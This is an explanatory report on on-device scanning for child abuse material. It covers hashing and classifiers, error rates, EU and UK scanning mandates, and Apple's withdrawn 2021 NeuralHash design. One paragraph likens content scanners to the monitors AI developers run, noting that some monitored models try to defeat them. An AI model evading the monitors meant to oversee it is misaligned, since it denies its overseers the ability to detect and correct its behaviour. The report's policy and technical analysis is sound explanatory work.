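# On-device content scanning mandates and their lessons for AI monitoring

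## What is on-device content scanning?

On-device content scanning is the automatic checking of photos, videos or messages on a person's own phone or computer, before an app encrypts them for sending or after it decrypts them on arrival. Engineers usually call it client-side scanning, where the client is the user's device. Its main target has been child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Police and intelligence agencies have lobbied for the technique since 2018, according to *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). Apple published the first concrete design in August 2021 and dropped it the following year.

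Phones have long run software that inspects the files on them, such as antivirus programs. Abelson and colleagues, fourteen computer-security specialists who oppose on-device scanning, argued that it differs from antivirus software because it acts against the phone's owner instead of protecting them. A supporter would answer that it acts only against owners who hold or send illegal material. Whether that is true depends on how often the scanner errs and what else its operators later set it to find.

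### Why encryption pushed the scanner onto the phone

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can unscramble it. Many companies that run online services encrypt data but can still read it. For example, a browser encrypts what it sends to a website, and the website's server decrypts it on arrival. A cloud storage firm may encrypt the files it keeps but hold on to the key. End-to-end encryption is stricter. *Outside Looking In* (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021) defines a service as end-to-end encrypted only if the sender and authorised recipients alone know the keys, so that the companies that carry, store or back up the data can learn nothing about its contents. WhatsApp and Signal work this way.

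End-to-end encryption prevents companies from scanning photos on their servers, where they had done most of their scanning. On an ordinary service, the server stores photos in readable form, and the provider can check them with large models and a staff of moderators (Facebook had 15,000 at the time of the 2021 report by Abelson and colleagues). On an end-to-end encrypted service, the server handles only scrambled data, which doesn't match anything on a list of illegal images. The photo is readable only on the sender's and recipient's devices, so anyone who wants to scan it has to do so there.

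Providers of encrypted services have other ways to find abusive content. A recipient can report a message, and message franking lets the recipient prove to the provider that the sender sent it. A provider can also analyze unencrypted data, such as profile pictures and the volume of messages an account sends. WhatsApp said in 2021 that it used such data to ban more than 300,000 accounts a month for suspected sharing of CSAM. Kamara and colleagues, writing for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, judged user reports and the analysis of unencrypted data the methods most likely to preserve the privacy users expect. But neither method reveals much about a chat between two people who willingly trade abuse images and keep their public profiles bland. Supporters of on-device scanning argue that nothing else will find CSAM on these services, as Martin reported in *UK leaves client-side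 scanning out of new child safety rules* (2026).

The two camps also disagree about whether scanning leaves the encryption intact. In a narrow sense it does, because nobody new receives a key. Abelson and colleagues called this moot if software has already searched the message. Kamara and colleagues argued that end-to-end encryption exists to keep third parties from learning even whether a message matches a list. This second argument is better, because people encrypt messages to control who learns what they send, and keys are only a means to that. It does not settle whether the loss of privacy is worth accepting.

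### One photo, from the camera to a report

Suppose a father sends his sister a photo of his children at the beach, over an encrypted app with a scanner in it. The process Abelson and colleagues described starts well before he takes the picture. The provider chooses a method for computing fingerprints of images, known as hashes, and gives it to an organisation that curates illegal material. This is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. Both can legally keep images that almost anyone else would commit an offence by possessing. The organisation computes a hash for each image in its collection and returns the list, which the provider installs on users' phones through an ordinary software update.

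When the father presses send, the scanner computes the fingerprint of his photo and compares it with the list. Some scanners instead use a classifier, a trained model that scores how closely the photo resembles illegal material, and compare the score with a set threshold. If the fingerprint matches nothing, or the score is below the threshold, the app encrypts the photo and sends it. Otherwise the scanner flags the photo. Because scanners on every phone would flag so many photos, Abelson and colleagues expected the provider's server to run a second automated check, possibly followed by human review of the photos still flagged. If the photo is still suspect, the provider reports it to the police or to a clearing house such as NCMEC, depending on local law. The curator keeps adding to the list, and phones receive new versions in later updates.

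Some designs don't send a report. Instead, the software may warn the sender and ask them to reconsider, block the photo, or notify a parent if the phone belongs to a child.

Scanning on a server follows nearly the same steps, but scanning on the phone has disadvantages for the operator. At least part of the detection software, along with the list or the model, sits on devices that the operator's adversaries own and can study. A phone also has less computing power than a data centre and has access to only one person's content, whereas a server can compare content across millions of accounts, as spam filters do to detect the latest spam. Computing the fingerprint on the phone and sending it to the server for comparison might recover some of these advantages, but Kamara and colleagues pointed out that anyone with access to the server could then compute the fingerprint of any picture, such as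 a political cartoon, and find out who had sent it.

### Fingerprints that survive resizing

A photo seldom stays the same file for long, because apps compress it, people crop it, and phones save it in other formats. If someone halves the height and width of an image on the curator's list before passing it on, it still looks like the same picture to a person, but a computer receives a different file with a quarter of the pixels.

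An ordinary hash, called a cryptographic hash, is designed not to match altered copies. According to Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a paper by the British communications regulator, changing a single pixel should produce a new hash with no similarity to the old one. Cryptographic matching therefore finds exact copies with a negligible error rate but misses the resized copy.

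A perceptual hash discards most of a photo's detail before producing a fingerprint. In aHash, one of the simplest versions, the software turns the photo grey, shrinks it to a grid of eight by eight pixels and calculates their average brightness. Each pixel brighter than the average becomes a 1 and every other pixel a 0, which gives a fingerprint of 64 digits. The original and the halved copy shrink to almost the same grid, so their fingerprints agree in all or nearly all places. To compare two fingerprints, the software counts the places where they differ (the Hamming distance) and declares a match if the count is at or below a threshold. With a threshold of five, for example, a resized copy that differs in two places matches, and an unrelated photo that differs in thirty does not.

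The systems in commercial use are more elaborate. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, from 2009, divides the image into squares and measures how sharply brightness changes within them. Meta's PDQ breaks the image into waves, and Apple's NeuralHash used a neural network. All three use perceptual matching, which Ofcom's *File-storage and file-sharing* guidance recommends over cryptographic matching for CSAM because it catches slightly altered copies.

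Because fingerprints tolerate small changes, two different images can have the same or matching fingerprints, which engineers call a collision. Collisions can happen by accident. Ofcom reproduced a pair of unrelated, unedited photographs that share a NeuralHash. The fingerprint also describes the picture as a whole, without identifying what is in it. In Ofcom's example, two very different photos of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photos of different hamburgers may.

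### Known material, novel material and grooming

A perceptual hash can only match an image that people have already reviewed and listed. It works well for this known material, and victims benefit because images of their abuse may circulate for years. But *CaseLinker* (2026), a paper on the analysis of child-exploitation cases, states that hash systems cannot detect new, unhashed material. They therefore cannot help a child whose abuse began too recently for any images to have been listed.

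Detecting new material requires a classifier, which developers train on illegal and innocent images until it can sort pictures that weren't in its training data. The European Commission's *Regulation laying down rules to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2022), a proposal still under negotiation in mid-2026, would require some providers to look for new as well as known material, on the grounds that new images can lead police to a child in present danger. But a classifier's mistakes are more troubling than chance hash collisions, which may involve a picture of almost anything. Because a classifier measures resemblance to illegal images, its errors will tend to fall on pictures that resemble them, such as a family's own photos of a naked toddler.

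Grooming, in which an adult solicits a child for sexual purposes, may involve no images. To find it, software has to analyse the text of conversations, often together with signals such as the age difference between the two people. The European Commission conceded that this is generally the most intrusive of the three kinds of detection for users, because it means scanning what people write to one another. It also wrote that the software does not "understand" a conversation but looks for known patterns. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), which permits providers to scan unencrypted messages, turns that description into a requirement that software scanning text be unable to deduce the substance of what it scans.

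The condition protects privacy but probably reduces accuracy, since a groomer and an affectionate relative can use the same words. Abelson and colleagues gave a cruder example from 2021, when Europol, the EU's police agency, was using a list of some 5,000 words to search for talk of drugs and guns. They expected that scanning everyone's phone with such a list would flag hunters, gun collectors and novelists.

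The 2026 European regulation accordingly requires a person to confirm a suspicion of novel material or grooming before the provider reports it. Matches with known material are subject only to a general duty of human oversight. Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026) statement also treats hash matching, the detection of unidentified images and protection from grooming as separate measures. Its grooming measures work mainly by stopping strangers from contacting children, which doesn't require anyone to read conversations.

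### How a detector errs

A scanner produces a false positive when it flags an innocent item, such as the father's beach photo, and a false negative when it misses an illegal one. Both kinds of scanner make both errors, and Ofcom knew of no perceptual hash that was free of them.

The threshold sets the balance between missed images and false matches. In the hash example, an operator who raises the permitted number of differences from five to ten will catch more altered copies of illegal images but also flag more unrelated photos. Lowering the number does the reverse. Ofcom noted that the right setting depends on which error does more harm in a given use. The threshold can be looser when a match only triggers a warning on the user's own screen than when it sends a name to the police.

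Three further terms describe how a detector performs on a whole population, and people often confuse them. The false positive rate is the share of innocent items the detector wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of all scanned items that are what the detector looks for, and in private messages it is very low. Precision is the share of flagged items that are correctly flagged. A detector with a very low false positive rate can still have poor precision if the base rate is even lower, because innocent items far outnumber the others.

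These terms are easily confused. In 2022, for example, the European Commission cited Microsoft's report that its tool for detecting grooming was 88% accurate. The Commission explained this to mean that of every 100 conversations the tool flags, reviewers can exclude 12. On that explanation, 88% is the tool's precision. It doesn't measure how many grooming conversations the tool misses or what share of innocent conversations it flags, and it doesn't mean that the tool judges 88% of all conversations correctly.

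Human review is the usual remedy for false positives. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a paper on methods for verifying media, recommends it for possible perceptual matches because of collisions and deliberate attacks. Review can't correct false negatives, because reviewers see only flagged content. It also means a stranger looks at the father's photo. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* leaves the amount of review to providers' judgement, asking them to base it on their confidence in the matching and adjust it as they find errors.

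### Scanning by choice and scanning by law

Most scanning to date has been the companies' own decision. Providers state in their terms of service that they will search for certain content, and customers accept the terms or go elsewhere. US law requires providers to report child sexual abuse once they become aware of it, but doesn't require them to search for it. The EU's 2026 regulation allows voluntary scanning by suspending confidentiality rules that would otherwise restrict it, but excludes end-to-end encrypted messages.

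A mandate takes the decision to scan away from the provider. Under the European Commission's 2022 proposal, a court or independent authority could order a provider to detect abuse on a service at significant risk of misuse. Britain's Online Safety Act lets Ofcom order a company to use accredited technology, which is technology certified as meeting published standards of accuracy. Martin reported that by mid-November 2026 Ofcom had not announced the accreditation of any product. The Commission wanted compulsion for two reasons. A handful of companies supplied the vast majority of reports while many others did nothing, and it argued that legislators should make a decision that affects users' rights so closely.

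Some cases fall in a grey zone, where a government presses companies to scan. In June 2026 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a plan involving firms such as Apple and Google for devices to scan for nude images, and the messaging service Signal attacked it as "mass surveillance", according to TechSpot's *Signal attacks UK plan to scan devices for nude images* (2026).

The difference between voluntary and mandatory scanning matters most to users when the scanner works badly. A company that scans by choice can loosen a threshold, switch the scanner off or abandon it before launch, as Apple did. If the company is under an order to scan, it has none of these options, and its customers may find the same scanner on every rival service. The error rate is then a matter of public policy, and someone outside the company has to be able to measure it.

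AI developers face a similar problem. They run monitors, which are automated systems that check what users ask of a model or what the model itself does, and flag some of it for action. Developers can usually read this traffic on their own servers, so the dispute over encryption mostly doesn't apply. But like content scanners, their monitors are imperfect detectors of rare events in a very large volume of traffic, and some of the users or models being monitored try to defeat them. Content scanning has operated under these conditions for well over a decade, with scrutiny from legislators, regulators and hostile researchers, and has left a public record of how well its detectors work.

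## Which governments have tried to require scanning, and what is in force?

As of early December 2026, no company in the European Union or Britain is publicly known to be under an order to scan private messages. The EU permits companies to scan unencrypted messages and has argued for four and a half years over whether to require more. Under British law, the regulator could order scanning, even of encrypted messages, but it has not announced approval of any scanning product. The British government has also promised a separate law against nude images on children's phones.

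| Measure | What it does | End-to-end encrypted messages | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2026/1881 | Lets messaging providers scan if they choose | Excluded | In force until 3 April 2028 |
| EU permanent regulation | In the Commission's 2022 version, lets authorities order providers to scan | Included in 2022; negotiators have since provisionally ruled out any duty to open them | Under negotiation |
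| UK Online Safety Act, section 121 | Lets Ofcom order providers to use accredited technology | Included, for child abuse content | In law; no accredited product announced by mid-November |
| UK filters for nude images | Would make phones and tablets block nude images for under-18s | The device would check images before any app encrypts them | Promised in September, with no date |

Neither the EU nor Britain has run a compulsory scanner on encrypted messages, so nobody knows how well one would work or how criminals would respond. Most published figures on scanning at scale come from companies that chose to scan content they could read on their own servers. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo as the companies that scan messages voluntarily in the EU. Evidence about scanners on phones comes from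 designs, laboratory attacks and Apple's abandoned system.

*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a summary of the European talks, also describes the different duties that India and China put on companies. In India, large messaging services must be able to identify who first sent a message, without disclosing its contents, if a court or authorised official orders it in a serious case. Chinese counter-terrorism law requires telecom and internet companies to give the authorities technical access and help with decryption. These duties may threaten privacy as much as scanning does, but they don't involve a detector that checks everyone's messages, so they add no evidence on how such detectors perform.

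### The European proposal for detection orders

The European Commission published its proposal on 11 May 2022. Its main instrument was the detection order, which would have required a provider to search its service for known images, new images or grooming. The proposal made no exception for end-to-end encrypted services, so their operators would have had to scan on users' devices. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) describes this as the tougher form of what opponents call "chat control".

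A proposal becomes EU law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, agree on a text. Parliament settled its position in November 2023. It kept detection orders but wanted each one to be approved by a judicial authority, limited in time, and used only as a last resort. It also rejected the scanning of encrypted messages.

The governments took two more years to reach a position. Denmark, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2025, tried to revive compulsory scanning orders that would cover encrypted services. Several member states strongly opposed them, and the German government voiced concerns. Denmark gave up on compulsory scanning that autumn (Pingen, 2025, *CSAM Regulation*), and on 26 November 2025 the governments agreed on a position without it. Under it, companies could keep scanning voluntarily, with a permanent legal basis.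 Platforms would have to assess the risk of abuse on their services, national authorities could order them to remove or block illegal content, and the riskiest services might have to help develop protective technology.

Some opponents thought the Council's text would compel scanning indirectly. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, a running log of the dispute, quoted the writer Ken Macon, who argued that the text would reward or penalise services according to whether they scanned, and so turn a voluntary practice into a business expectation. The worry was reasonable, since a company that a regulator has labelled high-risk will hesitate to refuse a tool the law allows. Negotiators have since removed some of the reasons for it. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a progress note from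 June, recorded a provisional agreement that providers would, in principle, choose their own protective measures. The Council's chair was also considering dropping the risk categories.

### How voluntary scanning lapsed and came back

Voluntary scanning has needed a legal exception in the EU since December 2020, when confidentiality rules for electronic communications began to cover messaging apps. Companies that had been checking messages for abuse images could no longer lawfully do so. The EU created a temporary exception in 2021 and extended it in 2024 until 3 April 2026. In December 2025, with the permanent law still unfinished, the Commission asked to extend it by two more years.

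On 11 March 2026 Parliament voted to narrow the exception sharply, and two rounds of talks with the Council failed within a week. Members rejected the extension on 26 March, by 311 votes to 228 according to Pingen, and the exception lapsed on 3 April.

The governments then began reviving the expired law. Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, encouraged them, telling national leaders on 18 June that it was time to move on with the file. The Council could not extend a law that had expired, so it had to issue the old text as a new regulation. In its June note, the Council's chair acknowledged that pressing on after Parliament had rejected the proposal would be unprecedented, and warned that a temporary fix might make the permanent law harder to agree. The governments still adopted the text on 2 July.

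The bill then went to a second reading in Parliament, where the rules favour the Council. A simple majority of those voting can defeat a bill at first reading, as happened in March, but at second reading opponents need an absolute majority of all members, 361 of 720, to reject or amend the Council's text. If they fall short, the text becomes law.

On 9 July, 314 members voted against the regulation, 276 voted for it and 17 abstained, leaving its opponents 47 votes short of the number needed to reject it. More than a hundred members did not vote, and each absence helped the regulation as much as a vote in favour. An amendment to confine scanning to suspects identified by the courts also fell short of the required number, although 322 members voted for it and 255 against. These counts come from Tsai's collection of posts by Patrick Breyer, a former member of the Parliament who campaigns against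 scanning.

Parliament passed an amendment that excluded end-to-end encrypted communications. The member governments adopted the regulation with that exemption on 23 July, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). Breyer called the exemption symbolic, because providers do not scan encrypted messages anyway. But it does mean that a company that put a scanner into its encrypted app could not rely on the regulation to make the scanning lawful.

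### What the three institutions want in the permanent law

Negotiators from the Parliament, Council and Commission have been meeting in trilogues since 9 December 2025. They have provisionally agreed on much of the permanent law, including how providers report abuse and nearly all the rules for a new EU Centre. This agency will keep a database of verified material and pass reports to the police. The negotiators still disagree about who may search private messages, for what, and with whose approval.

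The Council wants to permanently allow providers to search private messages on their own initiative. Its members disagree about what the searches should cover. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* summarises a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November, in which at least nine governments wanted to cover known images, new images and grooming. Several others would limit searches to images, and some would allow searches only for known images. The Commission, which asked for compulsory orders in 2022, now also supports making the voluntary regime permanent. Its representative complained that legal uncertainty keeps some providers from searching at scale across the EU.

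Parliament's negotiators would accept searches only if they looked for known material, targeted specific users and had a judge's prior approval. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, told Rudl that no text allowing mass surveillance would survive in court.

The words "voluntary" and "mandatory" are misleading here because they describe only the company's choice. Under the Council's version, a company can choose to scan everyone on its service, and users have no say. Parliament's version compels companies to scan, but only the people named in an order, so an innocent user is much less likely to be scanned. However, police could use a targeted order only to investigate someone they already had reason to look at, not to find offenders nobody had noticed, which is supporters' main reason for wanting general scanning.

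In June the Council's chair tried to combine voluntary searches with compulsory orders. Providers could search private content if they notified the EU Centre, and national authorities could suspend those searches or issue orders against specific users. Parliament remained very critical of the voluntary searches, even for known images, and a sixth trilogue at the end of September ended without agreement on private chats, as Rudl reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026). By early December the negotiators were discussing another mixture of voluntary scanning and broader orders. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German civil-liberties group, called it ridiculous, arguing that opponents of mass surveillance gain nothing from a deal that keeps it and adds further measures.

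Encryption had seemed closer to being settled. In June, the Council of the European Union recorded a provisional agreement that the law would create no obligation to decrypt data or give access to end-to-end encrypted data. Under the official wording, encrypted communications stay within the scope of the law, but providers have no duty to open them. Some press accounts describe this more broadly, as an exclusion of encrypted messages. A company could follow the official wording and still choose to scan messages on the phone before encrypting them.

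Encrypted messages therefore need a separate clause to protect them from voluntary scanning, like the one in the temporary regulation. Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of 2026, has proposed leaving such a clause out of the permanent law, according to a leaked document that Reuter described on 2 December. The German lawyers' association warned that omitting it could allow on-device scanning under the voluntary regime.

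The member states' ambassadors met the same day to discuss their negotiating mandate. Reuter did not report a result, and thought it far from certain that the trilogue planned for 8 December would conclude the talks. Voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages remains lawful until April 2028 if the trilogue fails. Even if it succeeds, detection orders will take time to arrive. As of June, Parliament wanted them available nine months after the law enters into force, while the Council wanted to wait two years but start voluntary searches at once.

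### Britain's power to order scanning

British law already includes the kind of power that EU governments gave up on in 2025. Section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom serve a notice on a social network, messaging app or search engine. A notice can require a messaging company to use accredited technology to find and take down child sexual exploitation and abuse content, or to prevent people from encountering it, whether users communicate it publicly or privately. Ofcom can also use the section against terrorism content, but only where users communicate it publicly. If no suitable technology exists for child abuse content, Ofcom can order the company to make its best efforts to develop or find some.

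The section has no exemption for encrypted services. It is an exception within the Act, because Ofcom's ordinary codes of practice, which recommend ways for companies to meet their general safety duties, may not recommend automated scanning of privately communicated content. Under the Act, whether content is public or private depends on how many people can see it, what restrictions there are on access and how easily people can pass it on, so a large open group on a messaging app may count as public.

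Several steps have to come before an order to use accredited technology:

1. The government publishes minimum standards of accuracy, on Ofcom's advice.
2. Ofcom, or a body it appoints, accredits a product that meets them.
3. Ofcom obtains a report on the particular service from an outside expert, whom the Act calls a skilled person.
4. Ofcom sends the company a warning notice that explains what it intends to require, and the company can respond.
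5. Ofcom decides whether the order is necessary and proportionate. It has to consider how common the illegal content is on the service, how far scanning would interfere with privacy and free expression, and whether something less intrusive would do.

An order can last up to three years, and the company can appeal to a tribunal.

In September 2023, shortly before the bill became law, the minister Lord Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could require scanning only where it was technically feasible. The Act doesn't contain those words, but the accreditation step has had a similar effect so far. The government did not publish the accuracy standards until 4 September 2026, so online claims that Ofcom issued a notice that spring must be wrong. According to Martin, the second step had produced no announced product by mid-November. Ofcom could have begun work on an order to develop technology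 after September, but it would still have needed the expert's report and the warning notice.

### The demand for filters on children's phones

The British government has also pursued scanning on the device itself. On 8 June 2026 it gave companies including Apple and Google three months to introduce features that would block children from taking and accessing naked photos on phones and tablets. If they did not, it would legislate to "force them to activate the technology", according to *UK government warns Big Tech over nude images sent by children*, an AFP story in The UK News. Starmer, then prime minister, told a technology conference that this was "not an impossible challenge".

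These filters would look for any nudity and block the image, whereas a detection order targets child abuse and leads to a report to the authorities. A false positive would therefore block a holiday photo, for example, but would not lead to a police inquiry. The software would still have to examine every picture on the device, which is why Signal objects.

On 8 September, Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told Parliament that the companies had made "significant commitments", including changes to their operating systems, but that these did not match the scale of the crisis. AppleInsider's *UK repeats demands for child safety features that Apple already made* (2026) objected that Apple's child-safety tools were already robust and were expanding with its next operating system. But the government wanted both companies to block the taking or sending of nude images across the whole device, and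 *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited Bloomberg's finding that neither did.

The government announced legislation the next day, in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026). Under its principles, devices must make it impossible for anyone under 18 to take, view or send nude images with any feature, including the camera and third-party apps. The filters must be on by default, and only adults who pass a robust age check may bypass them. Andy Burnham, who had by then succeeded Starmer, said companies would have to prove that a user is an adult.

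That last requirement would affect adults as well as children. If the filter is on by default and only an age check removes it, every new phone will arrive with a scanner running, and adults will have to prove their age to turn it off. The government gave no date for the law and said it would reconsider whether one was needed if companies acted first. By mid-November, a cross-party group in Parliament wanted to go further, with compulsory filters against child abuse images on all phones and tablets, whatever the owner's age (Bergmann, 2026, *Großbritannien*).

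### The case for scanning and the case against

Child-protection bodies argue that delay harms children. The Internet Watch Foundation, which curates Britain's list of known images, told the Irish government on 2 December that children's safety online was at risk unless the EU agreed its law without delay (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). A year earlier, it wrote that the technology for matching known images was effective, already in use and compatible with privacy. Ireland's Children's Rights Alliance also wants permanent detection rules, balanced with privacy rights (Murphy, 2026, *Ireland urged to push permanent EU online child sexual abuse detection rules*). A wider coalition of children's advocates wants those rules to cover grooming too.

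The matter feels urgent because reports of sexual extortion have risen steeply. A service the foundation runs for children received 19 reports in 2022 and 394 in 2025, and it received more in six months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Some of the rise may come from more children learning that the service exists, but that probably doesn't explain all of such a steep increase. The foundation also found that 91% of its child abuse reports in 2024 contained images that children had made themselves. This is a stronger argument for filters on the phone than for hash matching, which can only stop a picture from spreading after someone has reviewed and listed it.

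In the November cable, Spain's representative argued for scanning by citing more than 1,000 abuse videos that Spanish campaigners had found on TikTok. Outsiders could find those videos without reading private messages, and Parliament has itself proposed that the EU Centre search publicly accessible content. The example therefore doesn't bear on the negotiators' dispute over scanning private messages.

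Nearly 600 cybersecurity and privacy scientists signed an open letter before the ambassadors' meeting of 2 December, urging the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. Breyer (2026) publicised the letter in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. Abelson and colleagues had set out a technical version of the objection in 2021, when they called client-side scanning bulk interception spread across everyone's devices.

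The German lawyers' association objects on legal grounds. Its president, Stefan von Raumer, argued that letting companies choose whether to carry out surveillance without suspicion does not make it compatible with the rule of law. He would allow searches of private messages only for known material, on a judge's order and against named suspects, with protection for what people tell their lawyers. His position is close to Parliament's and, like it, would leave some offenders undiscovered.

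Whether general scanning is justified despite that drawback depends on how many offenders it finds that police would otherwise miss, and on how many innocent people it flags. The EU has had five years of voluntary scanning, but according to a representative of Digitale Gesellschaft, the Commission reached no clear conclusion in its own assessment on whether that scanning was proportionate.

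## How did Apple's 2021 scanning system work, and why was it withdrawn?

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would start checking customers' photo libraries for child sexual abuse images by the end of the year, although no law required this. The system never launched, but it is still the most fully documented design for on-device scanning because Apple published the cryptographic protocol, the attacks it expected and how it would counter each. Abelson and colleagues rejected the design but praised Apple for making it public before launch.

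The scanner would have checked photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage, as well as photos already there. It would not have covered messages, and customers could have avoided it by turning iCloud Photos off. But Eric Rescorla, then at Mozilla, pointed out on his blog, Educated Guesswork, that the phone would check photos even if customers only backed them up and never shared them.

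Apple did not end-to-end encrypt these photos at the time, so it could have scanned them on its servers, as other companies did. It objected that server scanning exposes every customer's photos to the company. Apple wanted to find accounts that held collections of known abuse images without learning anything about other photos. In its *Security Threat Model Review*, Apple (2021) added the more ambitious goal of letting customers confirm that the system worked as advertised without trusting Apple, or any group of organisations under a single government.

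### NeuralHash and the list of known images

The process began with NeuralHash, Apple's perceptual hash. NeuralHash was supposed to give an altered copy of an image exactly the same fingerprint as the original, whereas some other hashes give it only a similar one. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) gives the example of a colour photo and its black-and-white version, which have the same NeuralHash. Caudill (2021) explained that identical fingerprints simplified the matching and made Apple's cryptography possible. That cryptography can test whether two fingerprints are equal, but not whether they are close.

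NeuralHash would flag a parent's photo of a child in the bath only if the photo's fingerprint happened to match one on the list. When Apple compared 100 million innocent photos with NCMEC's fingerprints, it found three false matches.

The fingerprints on the list would come from NCMEC and other child-safety organisations. Apple could not check their work, because it could not legally hold the images. To guard against an organisation listing an innocent picture by mistake or under pressure from its government, Apple would use a fingerprint only if at least two organisations, in countries under different governments, had supplied it independently. If the American government forced NCMEC to add a photo of a protest, for example, Apple would discard the entry unless a foreign organisation had listed it too. The rule would also have discarded fingerprints of real abuse images that only one country's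 organisations had found.

Apple planned to build the finished list into its operating system and send the same copy to every phone worldwide, so that it could not give a chosen person a different list. It would also publish a short code computed from each version of the list, which users could compare with the code on their own phones. Matching codes would confirm that a phone had the official list, without revealing which images the list covered. An outside auditor could check where the entries came from by visiting Apple and examining proof that it had combined the organisations' lists correctly.

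### How the phone compared photos without revealing the result

Apple had to keep the list secret from the people whose phones carried it. If a phone revealed whether a photo matched, a collector of abuse images could test his files one by one and keep only those that no organisation had listed. Apple also had to avoid collecting the fingerprints of innocent photos. It addressed both problems with private set intersection, a family of methods that let two parties find the items their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which only Apple's server gets the result.

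The method depends on a kind of multiplication that is easy to do but practically impossible to undo. Ordinary multiplication is easy to undo, but it can still illustrate how the steps fit together.

Suppose Apple's secret number is 7 and an abuse image has the fingerprint 5. Apple multiplies them and puts the result, 35, on the list in the phone. Engineers call this blinding, because someone who reads the list sees 35 and cannot recover the 5 without the secret number.

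When the owner uploads a photo, the phone goes to the place on the list where that photo's fingerprint would belong. Many fingerprints share each place. Suppose it contains the 35. The phone picks a random number, say 3, and does two multiplications:

- It multiplies 3 by 35 to get 105, and uses 105 as the key to lock a small package of data, which Apple called a safety voucher.
- It multiplies 3 by the photo's own fingerprint, and sends the result to Apple with the voucher.

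If the photo's fingerprint is 5, Apple receives 15. It multiplies this by its secret number, 7, and gets 105, which opens the voucher. If the fingerprint is 6, Apple receives 18 and gets 126, so the voucher stays locked. Apple does not have the phone's random number, so it cannot work back from 18 to the fingerprint. The phone does the same work in both cases and receives no answer, so its owner cannot tell whether the photo matched.

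The real protocol replaces these numbers with points on an elliptic curve, where nobody knows a practical way to reverse the multiplication. It also uses a second random number and checks two places on the list for each photo.

Apple would fill any empty places on the list with random values that look like real entries. Bhowmick and colleagues acknowledged that a dishonest operator could use those places for extra targets. The cryptography does not prevent this, so Apple relied on safeguards outside the protocol. The protocol limits Apple to photos that match the list but cannot guarantee that the list contains only abuse images.

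### Why Apple could not open the first few matches

A single match is weak evidence because of collisions, so Apple wanted matches to stay unreadable until an account had about 30 of them. It chose that number to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion per year. It enforced the threshold with encryption rather than company policy, which an employee or a court could override.

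Each voucher had a second locked layer inside the first, containing a low-resolution copy of the photo and its NeuralHash. The phone locked the inner layers of all its real vouchers with a single key, which it never sent to Apple. It put a different piece of that key, called a share, in each voucher. Apple could reach a share only by opening the outer layer, which required a match.

Threshold secret sharing splits a secret into shares that are useless until someone has enough of them. In the simplest case, any two shares are enough. If the secret is the number 5, it can be stored as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. If the line rises by 2 with each step to the right, its height is 7 after one step, 9 after two and 11 after three, and each of those points is a share. A single share reveals nothing about the secret, because lines through one point can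 cross the axis at any height. Someone with two shares can draw the one line that joins them and follow it back to 5.

A higher threshold needs a curve with more bends, which takes more points to pin down. In Apple's example, someone splits a secret into a thousand shares, any ten of which recover it, while nine reveal nothing. With about 30 matches, Apple could rebuild the key and see the low-resolution copies of the matching photos. The outer layers would keep the other photos' vouchers locked.

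Apple could still have learned how many matches a customer had by counting the vouchers whose outer layers opened. To hide this number, the phone would mix in some fake matches, which opened in the same way but contained noise instead of a share. Apple could separate the real matches from the fakes only once the account had passed the threshold.

Apple slightly overstated the system's privacy when it wrote in its security review that its servers would learn nothing about a customer's photos below the threshold. Under the protocol that Bhowmick and colleagues described, the server would see a group of vouchers that were each either a real or a fake match, and could conclude that all the others were not matches. The researchers knew of protocols that hide this information too, but those did not meet Apple's limits on communication and computing.

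The threshold also meant that someone with ten or twenty listed images could have kept them in iCloud indefinitely without Apple finding out. Abelson and colleagues objected that child protection is too complex for a rule of "thirty strikes and you're out".

### From thirty matches to a report

Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's server would run a second perceptual hash on the low-resolution copies. This guarded against people who might alter innocent pictures so that NeuralHash flagged them, then send them to a victim. An attacker could study NeuralHash on their own phone but not the second hash, which Apple would keep secret on its servers.

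If the second hash confirmed the matches, an Apple employee would look at the copies. If they showed abuse, the reviewer would disable the account and report it to NCMEC. The customer could appeal to have the account restored. If the pictures were innocent, the reviewer would pass the case to Apple's engineers instead of reporting it.

Human review was also a second defence against a corrupted list. Apple did not have the original images, so reviewers would judge only whether a picture showed child abuse, not whether it matched an entry. If two governments had got photos of a protest onto the list and a customer had stored 30 of them, the reviewer would have seen protesters and made no report. To have that customer reported, the governments would also have had to coerce Apple's reviewers.

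### Could Apple have kept its promises?

Child-protection groups welcomed the plan. WeProtect Global Alliance's *Apple’s fresh approach to child protection can be a game-changer* treats Apple's assurance that it could preserve users' privacy as critical. Sarah Gardner, who runs the child-safety group Heat Initiative, later wrote to Apple that user privacy and child safety could coexist. She added that finding abuse images respects the privacy of the victims shown in them, a privacy interest that critics of scanning seldom consider.

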